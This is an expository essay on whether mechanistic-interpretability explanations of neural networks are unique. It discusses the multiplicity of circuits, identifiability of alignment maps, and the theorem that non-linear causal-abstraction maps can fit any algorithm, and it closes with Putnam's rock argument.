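Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that the different circuits found for one task are interchangeable, using GPT-2 and indirect object identification. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of analysis settings, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of its edges. About 48 per cent of the circuits lay mainly in the early layers and 44 per cent mainly in the late ones. Interchangeable circuits should behave alike, but the agreement between these was barely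 above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

I would not put too much weight on that figure for kappa, if only because many of Mahale's circuits may not work very well.

A third of them had only ten edges. Over half had to satisfy only a lenient measure of faithfulness, which 13 of 3,960 candidates failed, while 78 per cent failed another measure. Two circuits that each capture little of what the model does will often differ even when they don't represent two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues studied a much simpler task, so both results may be right for the cases they cover.

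Chen and colleagues explain their pairs of circuits by the way contributions add up in the model. If the model's decision depends on a total to which thousands of edges contribute, many different subsets of the edges will add up to nearly the same total. As long as the right answer wins by some margin, small differences in the total don't change it, so all these subsets give the same answers. Their proof assumes that the contributions add up approximately linearly. Language models are also known to contain backup components, which stay largely inactive until the experimenter removes the main ones. Chen and colleagues deny that backups explain their pairs, because they find both circuits active when the model runs normally.

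Yavuz tested such sums on a small scale, using questions that take two steps. In one about *The Lion King*, the model has to work out that the main character is Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons, gave them the values they have when the model answers only the first step, and found that the model often switched to the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz tested them all, on about ten questions in each of three models. Among the questions on which changing all 12 neurons worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the model's preference on 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

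Separate subsets were more common when the model's preference for its answer was weaker. They existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, and for 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data and calls the result exploratory, but simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect it. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the margin by 1. With a margin of 4, any five neurons reverse the preference, and 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. With a margin of 7, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight out of 12 share at least four. The combined effects that Yavuz measured were roughly additive, though somewhat smaller than the sum of the single effects.

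Redundancy explains only some of the results in the XOR experiments. Spare units give one algorithm several locations, but Méloux and colleagues also found two algorithms that map perfectly onto the same network. The hand-built network has no spare units, yet both the counting reading and the OR-and-AND reading fit it.

### Choosing the smallest explanation

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several theories that fit, and many methods for finding circuits favor small circuits. In the XOR experiments, this preference could not pick out one mapping, because all 159 were minimal.

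Chen and colleagues took the idea much further in GPT-2. They started from 11 edges shared by 20 of their circuits and searched for the smallest subset that still worked, which had three edges. With only these three edges, the model identifies the right name in 86.7 per cent of cases. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, but removing any two lowers it to about 31 per cent.

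Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no essential components, but their evidence is mixed. When they forbade the search to use the three edges, the circuits it found averaged 52.3 per cent, about what guessing between two names would give. They obtained good circuits without these edges only after splitting the task in two by the order of the names. So the three edges look like a common core for the whole task, and whether they are essential depends on how one defines the task.

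Another possibility is to make the network itself sparse, so that it has fewer spare connections. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) includes a model in which only 3.7 million of 110 million parameters are nonzero. The model's circuits for different prompt templates still overlapped little, so sparsity failed to produce a single circuit for the task. This doesn't show that several circuits fit the same prompt, since the model may really process the templates differently.

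Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria based on causal abstraction, or several criteria at once. They also consider no longer requiring a unique explanation. Any explanation that works may be enough to predict or control a network, but incompatible explanations that work equally well are a problem for someone who wants to understand it. Scientists in some fields accept several valid theories of the same thing, and Méloux and colleagues think interpretability researchers might have to as well.

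Some evidence suggests that stricter criteria make the resulting circuits more alike. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that 12 runs of one method on GPT-2 produced circuits that mostly overlapped by 50 to 70 per cent, far more than the pairs that Chen and colleagues found. The method requires a circuit to reproduce the model's probabilities for every word in its vocabulary. When Chen and colleagues ran it on indirect object identification, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34 per cent. The figure fell to 6 per cent when they required a circuit only to get the name right.

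## Which differences between alignments matter

Suppose we know the straight-line distances between ten towns on a flat plain. We can draw a map from these distances, but we can't tell which way is north, because turning, shifting or reflecting the map leaves every distance the same. The distances identify the map "up to" those changes.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines identifiability more generally. Hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish form an equivalence class. If the evidence determines the class but not which member is correct, the answer is identifiable up to that class. For an alignment map, the evidence usually consists of interchange interventions. Some of the differences these interventions cannot resolve are harmless, such as the orientation of the map, while others concern what the network does.

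### Five kinds of difference

**Coordinates inside one subspace.** The XOR network with two copies of its AND unit has the score h1 − h2 − h2′. If the variable AND is aligned with both copies, the alignment map can use h2 and h2′ as coordinates, or rotate them by 45 degrees so that one coordinate is proportional to their sum and the other to their difference. To exchange AND, the intervention copies both coordinates from the source and then undoes any rotation, so h2 and h2′ take their source values with either choice of coordinates.

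The same holds for every rotation R that DAS might learn. Let P1 again keep one variable's coordinates and set the rest to 0. If D is a further rotation that never mixes those coordinates with the others, then D and P1 can change places, so

(D·R)⁻¹ · P1 · (D·R) = R⁻¹ · D⁻¹ · P1 · D · R = R⁻¹ · P1 · R.

The two maps produce exactly the same interventions and don't conflict. Exchanging whole subspaces therefore can't justify giving a meaning to a single axis inside one of them.

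**Labels.** We can read h2 = 1 as "AND is 1" or as "NAND is 0", where NAND is the opposite of AND. If we adjust the last step of the algorithm to match, both readings predict the same result for every exchange, so this difference is harmless too. The difference between the OR and XOR readings of h1 does matter, because they group its activations differently and no change of labels turns one into the other.

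**Level of detail.** The counting algorithm for the XOR network describes the same process as the OR-and-AND algorithm, but more coarsely, so both descriptions can be true. If we merge OR and AND into a single variable whose value is the pair (OR, AND), and rename the pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) as 0, 1 and 2, we get the counting algorithm. The remaining pair, (0, 1), never occurs on ordinary inputs.

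Evidence for a finer description also supports the coarser one, but not the reverse. A network that passes every exchange of OR and AND, separately and together, must also pass the test for the count, in which the experimenter exchanges both from one source. A good score for a coarse algorithm does not show which finer algorithm underlies it, and two finer algorithms can conflict. In the experiment with BERT, the subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words turned out to hold the identity of one of them.

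In the network with two AND units, exchanging either h2 or h2′ alone has the effect that the algorithm predicts for AND. Aligning AND with h2 is therefore compatible with aligning it with h2′, unless each alignment is taken to mean that AND is found nowhere else. Méloux and colleagues still count the two as competing because they describe different causal paths from input to output.

The location matters to anyone who wants to change the network, because if they remove one copy, the other may still perform the same computation.

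**A different causal structure.** *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares two circuits that take four bits. Both use XNOR, which gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

- The two-stage circuit computes B1 = XNOR(A1, A2) and B2 = XNOR(A3, A4), then answers XNOR(B1, B2).
- The one-stage circuit computes D2 directly from all four bits and gives it as the answer. It also computes D1 = XNOR(A1, A2), which affects nothing else.

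The circuits give the same answer to all 16 inputs. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), B1 and D1 are both 1 and the answer is 0. Setting B1 to 0 makes it equal to B2, so the two-stage circuit answers 1. Setting D1 to 0 leaves the one-stage circuit's answer at 0. This is a true conflict, because the comparison of the first two bits contributes to the answer in the two-stage circuit but not in the one-stage circuit.

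Yet an invertible function, B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2), turns every state of the one-stage circuit into a state of the two-stage circuit. But to imitate the intervention B1 = 1 in the one-stage circuit, we have to fix D1 at 1 and also rewire D2 so that it computes XNOR(A3, A4). We can therefore describe either circuit as the other only if we count such rewiring as an intervention, rather than allowing only fixed values.

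### Changes that preserve every abstraction

In October 2026, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger published a theorem that distinguishes harmless changes of description from the kind that relates these two circuits. Their paper, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, starts from a representation whose coordinates are divided into separate blocks. In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own block. The analyst can compute the variable's value from that block alone, and can set the variable by setting the whole block to fixed values.

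Now suppose an invertible function T rewrites the representation in new coordinates. Zaghw and colleagues ask which functions T are certain to leave a constructive abstraction constructive, whatever the high-level variables are. The answer is exactly those of the form

T = σ ∘ D.

Here D changes each block separately by any invertible function, linear or not. Then σ moves coordinates to new positions, and the analyst updates the record of which positions belong to which variable. The permutation σ must be compatible, meaning that it can move a coordinate only to a position with the same set of possible values.

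One half of the proof shows how to read and set a variable after the change. To read it, we find its coordinates in their new positions, undo D for that block, and apply the old reading. To set it, we apply D to the old block values and write the results in the new positions. Both operations involve only that variable's coordinates.

For the other half, Zaghw and colleagues use the most detailed abstraction possible, in which each variable is the full content of its block. If T preserves this abstraction, each old block can be recovered from its own new block alone. Since T is invertible, it must match old and new blocks one to one, so it has the form σ ∘ D.

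Their example of a function outside this class has two bits, each a block of its own:

T(x1, x2) = (x1 XOR x2, x2).

Call the new coordinates y1 and y2. The table shows what setting x1 to 0 looks like in each set of coordinates.

| x1, x2 | y1, y2 | x1, x2 after setting x1 to 0 | y1, y2 after setting x1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
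| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The intervention writes a constant in the old coordinates, but in the new ones it copies y2 into y1, so the value it writes depends on the current state. Reading x1 also requires both new coordinates, because x1 equals y1 XOR y2. Every matching pair of operations still has the same effect in both descriptions, but the variables no longer have separate blocks. The function between the one-stage and two-stage circuits fails for the same reason, with XNOR in place of XOR. So does the 20-degree rotation in the AND network, where h1 was a mixture of p and q.

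A function outside the class must break at least one abstraction, though it may preserve others. Suppose four bits are split into the blocks (x1, x2) and (x3, x4), and the high-level variables are x1 XOR x2 and x3 XOR x4. XORing x3 into both x1 and x2 mixes the blocks, turning the state (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1, 0), for example. But x3 enters the first variable twice and cancels out, so that variable is still the XOR of the first two coordinates. An analyst interested only in these two variables would lose nothing by the change.

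Zaghw and colleagues also show that two abstractions on the same blocks differ only in the names of the high-level values if both group the values of each block in the same way.

All this assumes that we already have the blocks, the algorithm and an exact abstraction between them. Zaghw and colleagues do not show how to find any of the three, which they list as an open problem. DAS searches for an abstraction, while the theorem describes how far one can rewrite an abstraction that is already correct. We therefore can't use the theorem to choose between two algorithms that both pass an interchange test.

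They illustrate the theorem with autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress data and then reconstruct it. They trained a reference model and ten others on artificial data generated from four known factors, two per block, but excluded six of the ten because those six reconstructed the data too poorly. They then changed one factor by editing a block in the reference model, and used a fitted map to carry the edit to the matching block of another model. The errors in the edited outputs were 0.7 per cent of the data's variance in the reference model and between 0.9 and 1.2 per cent in the other four. To fit the readings, they used the true factor values, which nobody has for a language model.

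According to Joshi and colleagues, how much ambiguity is tolerable depends on the task. Sorting inputs into two classes with a linear boundary may require knowing a representation only up to an affine map, which is an invertible linear map plus a shift. Steering a model, which means changing its behaviour by altering its activations, may require the right block of coordinates but not the right axes within it. Editing a single fact may require individual coordinates. Joshi and colleagues propose these requirements but leave it to experiments to find the weakest guarantee that works for each task.

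### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

When one network fits several algorithms, it may be easier to test whether two networks run the same algorithm than to identify that algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They then compare samples of implementations.

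Their procedure, called Congruity, first makes variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the behaviour. These variants should share the original's interpretation. It then measures how well a linear map can turn the activations of one network into those of another, in both directions. Let a be the share of trials in which a version of the first network is at least as close to another version of itself as to the second network, and let b be the same share for the second network. Then

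congruity = 1 − |a + b − 1|.

If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variants only about half the time, so a and b are near 0.5 and congruity is near 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants, a and b are 1 and congruity is 0. If a and b are both 0.8, congruity is 0.4.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built them into transformers, the type of network used for most language models. They made 100 variants of each, for a total of 600 networks, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and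 counting.

The 0.43 is relevant to which differences matter because the variations in the first group include sorting in ascending versus descending order, a difference many analysts would call harmless. Congruity counts it as a partial difference, so analysts still have to decide what counts as equivalent.

The second experiment used indirect object identification, the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia, another family of language models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva could not explain some exceptions, such as a raised score between the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and GPT-2 Medium.

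They also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens. It was significantly higher for full stops and closing brackets, which depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

The first experiment is the strongest evidence because the algorithms were known. In the second, the variants came from altering components outside circuits that earlier researchers had reported. Chen and colleagues found several nearly separate circuits for the same task in GPT-2, so a component outside the reported circuit may still belong to another working circuit. If so, the altered networks might not share the original's interpretation.

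Sun and Toneva also prove, under several assumptions, that

distance between interpretations ≤ spread 1 + spread 2 + distance between representations + error terms.

The spread of an interpretation is the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. An interpretation that only describes a network's input-output behaviour has a huge spread, because networks that work in very different ways implement it. For such an interpretation, similar representations guarantee very little. The bound is informative only for interpretations detailed enough to exclude most networks. An analyst could not identify the shared algorithm from even a perfect congruity score, although such a score could justify studying a small network in place of a large one.

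### Does an explanation have to be unique?

On a pragmatic view, two explanations that let people predict and control a network equally well are both acceptable, even if they give conflicting accounts of the mechanism. When critics objected that DAS can work through normally dormant pathways, its defenders replied in part that the resulting explanations still allow prediction and control.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defends a related position, explanatory pluralism, which judges each way of dividing a network into parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention in a given context. A division that suits one purpose may cut across a division that suits another. Researchers often speak instead of finding a network's "ground truth" features, which assumes that the network has one natural division.

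Pluralism explains differences in level of detail well, since people use coarse and fine descriptions to answer different questions. It explains the XOR results less easily, because Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the type of description fixed and still found explanations that disagreed.

Other researchers think that a claim about a mechanism is a factual claim about the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. They define the field as the search for explanations that are, among other things, causal, falsifiable and "ontic", meaning they concern what is really in the system. On this view, if a network compares the first two bits and uses the result, an explanation in which that result has no effect is false, even if the explanation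 is useful.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that this position makes identifiability more important, because a realist who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. A preference for simple explanations cannot always decide between candidates. In the paper's example, a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal explanations. The same problem arises with the copies h2 and h2′. Swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so no rule based on the network's structure can prefer one to the other.

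Joshi and colleagues argue that identifiability matters even to pragmatists, who care only about results. Pragmatists still have to test an explanation on some stand-in for the situations they care about, and passing that test is informative only if explanations that would fail in use would also fail the test. As examples of such failures, they cite edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers built on a model's internal features that fail on new kinds of data. I find this persuasive, but it establishes less than the realist wants, because a pragmatist needs to exclude only the rival explanations that make different predictions about the intended use.

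The way researchers write suggests that many want more than usefulness. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. In one common pattern, researchers changed a component, observed an effect and then called the component "the" circuit.

Philosophers of science call the general problem underdetermination, where the evidence fits several incompatible theories. Méloux and colleagues compare it with two formulations of classical mechanics. The Lagrangian formulation describes a system by positions and velocities, and the Hamiltonian by positions and momenta. The two formulations posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

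The comparison suits some alignments better than others. For ordinary mechanical systems, a standard transformation converts each formulation into the other, much like a change of coordinates, and many physicists regards them as one theory in two forms. By contrast, the locations h2 and h2′ seemed as good as the pair until the experimenter exchanged OR and AND together. Since researchers can set any activation in a network to any value, a tie on one test may just mean that they should run another.

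Geiger, Harding and Icard separate two questions that people in this dispute tend to conflate. The first is whether a system implements an algorithm. They allow the analyst to rewrite the system's variables by an invertible translation and then group them. If the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the result, the system implements it. This establishes a form of control, because for every change to the algorithm's variables there is an operation on the system with the matching effect. They doubt that anyone could ask for more than this for one fixed behaviour of one system. If the choice of translations is permissive, the one-stage circuit then implements the two-stage algorithm.

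Their second question is whether the algorithm explains what the system does. They set a higher standard here because we usually want to understand more than the cases we have already tested. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two results agree. If the child does this by the two-stage algorithm, the skill should carry over to pairs of arrows as soon as the child can tell up from down. If it doesn't, the child had at most a notion of sameness for shapes and faces.

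The best-fitting algorithm may also be the wrong choice. A network might follow the two-stage algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as equal. An algorithm that included this exception would fit the network perfectly. But Geiger, Harding and Icard note that we can explain the network's wrong answer as a misrepresentation of the pair only if we keep the simpler algorithm, which fits slightly less well.

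They expect an explanation to predict new cases only if the map picks out representations the system itself uses. Requiring the map to be linear is one attempt to ensure this, and the right restriction may differ between kinds of systems or tasks.

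## Alignment maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS learns a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function on a layer's activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that with this freedom, and under five assumptions, a network that solves a task aligns perfectly with every algorithm that solves it. A perfect score therefore rules out almost no algorithm that solves the task. The theorem covers input-restricted interventions, the kind DAS uses. It holds for exchanges of one or several variables, even when the source run already contains an exchange.

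The map in their proof works like a lookup table, and four inputs are enough to show how.

### A map that supplies the algorithm

The AND network described earlier rotates its inputs p and q by 20 degrees and outputs "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. Consider a far-fetched hypothesis about it: an algorithm that first computes V = p XOR q, then outputs "true" if p is 1 and V is 0. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. (The example is invented, but the construction follows the proof.)

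No rotation aligns V with this network. For the base (1, 0) and the source (0, 0), the algorithm keeps p = 1 from the base and takes V = 0 from the source, so it outputs "true". The network outputs "false" on both inputs, so it still outputs "false" if we exchange the whole layer. Exchanging only the part along one direction brings h1 + h2 to at most 1.35, whichever direction we choose, which is too low for the network to output "true".

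An unrestricted map φ succeeds. If we number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, φ can send the hidden state of input n to (n, n). The first coordinate is assigned to V and the second is left over. Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so the first determines V and the second preserves p.

To exchange V, we take the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base. With source 1 and base 3, this gives the point (1, 3). No input produces that point, so we can still choose which hidden state corresponds to it. To match the algorithm, the output must be "true", so we pick an unused hidden state whose sum exceeds 1.8, such as h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.

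The table gives the answer the algorithm requires for each pair. An asterisk marks the four pairs in which base and source are the same.

| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | false* | false | false | false |
| (0, 1) | false | false* | false | false |
| (1, 0) | true | false | false* | true |
| (1, 1) | true | false | false | true* |

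The other 12 pairs create combinations that no input produces. Three of them require "true", so we send them to the hidden states (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0). The remaining nine require "false", so we send them to (−1, 0), (−2, 0) and so on up to (−9, 0). The IIA is now 16/16, and we can always extend φ to an invertible function on the whole plane.

The map identifies the input, computes V and combines it with p, while the network contributes only its threshold. To fit a different algorithm for AND, we would only have to fill in the 12 free cells differently. The abstraction function that reruns the specification from a history variable succeeds for much the same reason.

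The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Each coordinate of φ identifies the whole hidden state. The leftover coordinates carry forward the values of all earlier variables, so later variables can still depend on them after an exchange. Whenever an exchange creates a new combination, φ assigns it an unused hidden state from which the rest of the network produces the required answer. The proof does not require φ to be continuous, so two neighbouring points may correspond to hidden states that are far apart.

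### The five assumptions

The inputs must be countable, meaning that one could list them, even if the list never ends. Texts made of tokens and images made of pixels are countable. Countability guarantees enough unused hidden states, because countably many inputs and exchanges take up only countably many hidden states, while any region of a layer contains uncountably many. Lists of arbitrary real numbers, like the objects in the equality task, are not countable, although a computer can store only finitely many of them.

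Finite precision also limits the construction in practice, because the proof lets one coordinate identify the entire input. A 32-bit number has at most about 4.3 billion values, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens yields 125 trillion three-token texts, so each variable would need several coordinates on a real computer.

Every layer must be input-injective, which means that different inputs never produce the same activations. The XOR network violates this assumption because (0, 1) and (1, 0) share a hidden state. That state discards information that the algorithm with "x and not y" and "y and not x" uses, so no map of any kind could raise that algorithm's score above 11/16.

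Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights are input-injective with probability 1. Two given inputs can collide in a layer only if some weight takes one exact value, which has probability zero when the weight is drawn from a continuous distribution. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero. The proof ignores rounding. They don't prove the same for trained language models, but they cite evidence that a text's embedding reveals almost as much as the text itself.

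They also looked for collisions in a small network trained on the equality task and found none among 1.28 million random inputs, in ten repetitions. But the activations were much closer together than the inputs. The smallest distance they found was about 0.085 between inputs and 0.0003 between third-layer activations. A map could in principle tell such close activations apart, but gradient descent may not find one that does.

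For an algorithm with variables in several layers, the proof also requires that the artificial states that an exchange creates in one layer remain distinct in the next. Keeping the real inputs distinct does not guarantee this.

Every layer must also be output-surjective, meaning that for each possible answer, some hidden state makes the network score that answer above all others. Since networks are continuous, nearby hidden states then give the same answer, so uncountably many hidden states produce each answer. The assumption can fail if a layer is too narrow. Suppose a layer has one activation h and the scores for three answers are −h, 0 and h. The second answer ties with the others at h = 0, but it never scores higher than both. Language models have tens of thousands of possible output tokens and could have this problem, but Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work that found it to be rare.

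The algorithm and the network must have matchable orderings. This means that each variable has its own coordinate, a variable that depends on another is in a later layer, and every layer has at least one coordinate left over. A network with one hidden layer therefore can't fit two intermediate variables if one depends on the other. A large language model easily meets the condition for a typical hypothesis with one or two variables.

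Finally, the network must solve the task. When base and source are the same input, as in the four pairs with asterisks in the table, the exchange changes nothing, so no map can correct a wrong answer. The abstract's claim that "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm" is therefore broader than the theorem, which covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network.

Apart from injectivity, these assumptions barely limit how the network reaches its answers. If they hold, the existence of a perfect unrestricted map provides no evidence for one algorithm over another that gives the same answers.

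### Flexible maps on the equality task

A map may exist without gradient descent being able to find it. To see how much flexibility helps in practice, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map:

- The identity map leaves the activations as they are, and a search assigns whole units to the variables.
- The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This is the map that DAS normally uses.
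- The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet, which is a neural network that one can run backwards.

Each layer of a RevNet splits its input into halves a and b and computes

a′ = a + F(b), b′ = b + G(a′).

The map computes a′ = a + F(b) and then b′ = b + G(a′). Its inverse computes b = b′ − G(a′) and then a = a′ − F(b). With F(b) = b² and G(a′) = 3a′, the pair (1, 2) becomes (5, 17), and the inverse recovers 17 − 15 = 2 and then 5 − 4 = 1. F and G need not be invertible, so they can be small neural networks. Adding layers or widening them lets the map perform more complicated calculations.

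The equality task asks whether w = x and y = z are both true or both false. Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units on this task, and trained each map on 1.28 million exchanges. The identity map generally scored worst. For the two algorithms with equality variables, the linear map's IIA fell substantially in the third layer, much as it had in the original DAS experiment. A ten-layer RevNet reached a nearly perfect IIA in all three layers.

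An analyst using a linear map would conclude that the network represents the equalities early and then combines them into an answer. The RevNet's scores don't support any such conclusion about location. By the third layer, the equalities may be hard to recover with a rotation, but the activations still contain enough information for a more powerful map to recover them.

The third algorithm stores the object w, and its IIA stayed near 0.50 with every map. The theorem implies that a better map exists, so Sutter and colleagues checked how well the RevNet fitted its training data. Its IIA on those data never exceeded 0.55 when it was trained on all 1.28 million exchanges, but rose above 0.99 when it was trained on only 1,000. The RevNet could therefore memorise a small set of exchanges but not the full set, which in this case was large enough to prevent a spurious fit.

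A network with random weights cannot solve the task, yet the most complex RevNet alignment map reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80 per cent in the first layer for the algorithm with both equalities. The test used interventions that were not in the training data, so the map hadn't just memorised its examples. A random layer preserves most of the information in its input, and the RevNet can learn to compare the objects itself. As the network was trained, simpler maps gradually achieved high scores too.

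### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with four Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification. For example, the correct answer for "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" is "Juana".

Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, and it answers with the other person's name. Suppose the base is the sentence about Juana and Kristi, and the first person is the giver in the source. After the exchange, the algorithm treats Juana as the giver and answers "Kristi". The maps acted on the middle layer of each model.

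Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a RevNet as the map, models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100 per cent at random initialisation. The two smaller models also aligned well after training, though not perfectly. Sutter and colleagues suggest that in small models, long training concentrates the activations in a few directions, which makes the necessary information harder to extract.

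The theorem does not predict these scores because it assumes that the network solves the task, and an untrained model does not. The four-input example suggests an explanation. A flexible map can control the output for every pair except those in which base and source are the same, and random sampling from a large data set almost never produces such a pair. For all other pairs, the map can detect who is giving and move the activations to a state that produces the right name.

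The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including at the start. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000, when the model may have been predicting common words and largely ignoring the context. RevNets with one or two layers succeeded only later. The linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy most closely and came near 100 per cent only at the end of training.

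This favours the linear map as a measure of how a model performs a task, since such a measure should be low while the model can't do the task. But the linear map still sometimes scored above the model's accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that it too can learn part of the task. They lean towards reading the result as support for linear representations but admit they cannot justify this formally.

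In a further experiment, the training and test sets contained different names, and the IIA on the test set was low. The algorithm's variable depends only on the order of the names, so a map that had isolated it should work for any pair of names. The low IIA suggests that the map had learned to handle the particular names in its training data.

### Overfitting and restricted maps

One reply is that the theorem merely describes overfitting, and Sutter and colleagues largely accept this. Their proof relies on perfect information about both the hidden states and the rest of the network. It does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs.

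But "overfitting" covers two different problems here. A map may memorise its training exchanges, as the RevNet did with 1,000 examples of the algorithm that stores w. A held-out test set exposes this. A map may also learn to carry out the task itself, as seems to have happened in the untrained networks, and then it can do well on held-out exchanges too. An ordinary random split of the data would have missed one such map. The test with new names revealed it only because the analysts changed something that the map depended on but the algorithm ignores.

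Most researchers use linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. In the AND example, no rotation aligned the network with V, which shows how much this restriction can exclude. But restricting maps to linear ones doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since the rival algorithms in the XOR experiments fitted without any learned map. Earlier work with linear maps also sometimes found above-chance scores in random networks.

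The restriction to linear maps must itself be justified, usually by the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces. If a network encodes a variable nonlinearly, a linear search may miss it and the analyst may reject the right algorithm. But if the analyst allows nonlinear maps, an IIA of 1 may reflect the map's flexibility rather than the network's algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

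How serious the dilemma is for language models depends on whether they use non-linear representations. In their essay on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues write that nobody has yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though they cite small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear "onion" representations.

Sutter and colleagues count some findings about language models, such as a model's circular arrangement of the days of the week, as evidence against linearity. Geiger and colleagues treat this kind of structure as a linear feature with several dimensions. Their description is the relevant one for an alignment map, because a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can assign a whole plane to one variable. DAS could therefore exchange the day of the week without a curved map.

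I find the absence of known counterexamples only moderately reassuring, because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods. Neuroscientists also commonly use linear maps to relate brain activity to computational models, and they too disagree about the restriction, with some considering arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others needlessly strict.

The same difficulty arose earlier with probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property on its own. Researchers proposed remedies such as control tasks but never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, they expect that analysts will have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, with no principled rule for doing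 so.

Their results show that a high IIA from a flexible map is weak evidence by itself, but not that causal abstraction is useless. A high IIA is stronger evidence if the map is simple, if the same kind of map fails on an untrained network, and if the map still works on inputs that differ from its training data.

### A rock that implements every automaton

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam made an argument of the same form, which philosophers have debated since. He argued that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. Putnam was arguing against the view that having a mind consists in running the right program, which would then imply that a rock has a mind too.

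An automaton that alternates between states A and B can be mapped onto a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam assumed that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so we can divide its history into seven one-minute stages, s1 to s7, that share no physical states. If a means "in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b means "in s2, s4 or s6", the rock passes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's alternation between A and B. As with φ, we choose what each state stands for only after working out what it needs to match.

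Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that implementation requires more than a matching history. If the automaton goes from state A to state B, then whenever the system is in a state that stands for A, it must move to one that stands for B, however it got there. This also applies to transitions that never occurred. The rock fails this requirement because slightly different surroundings could have sent it into some other state. Interventions impose a similar requirement in causal abstraction.

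Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which every open physical system implements an automaton's trace over a finite period. A trace is the sequence of states in one run. Matching a trace would not be enough to identify a neural network's algorithm, since even the idle unit h3 in the XOR network takes the right values on every ordinary run.

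Chalmers found that his stricter requirement does not always remove the problem. A system that records every input so far and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour as the system. Each record can stand for the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs, and the dial supplies further physical states for any automaton states that the inputs never reach. For example, if such a system always outputs 0, it implements an automaton that checks whether each input number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless.

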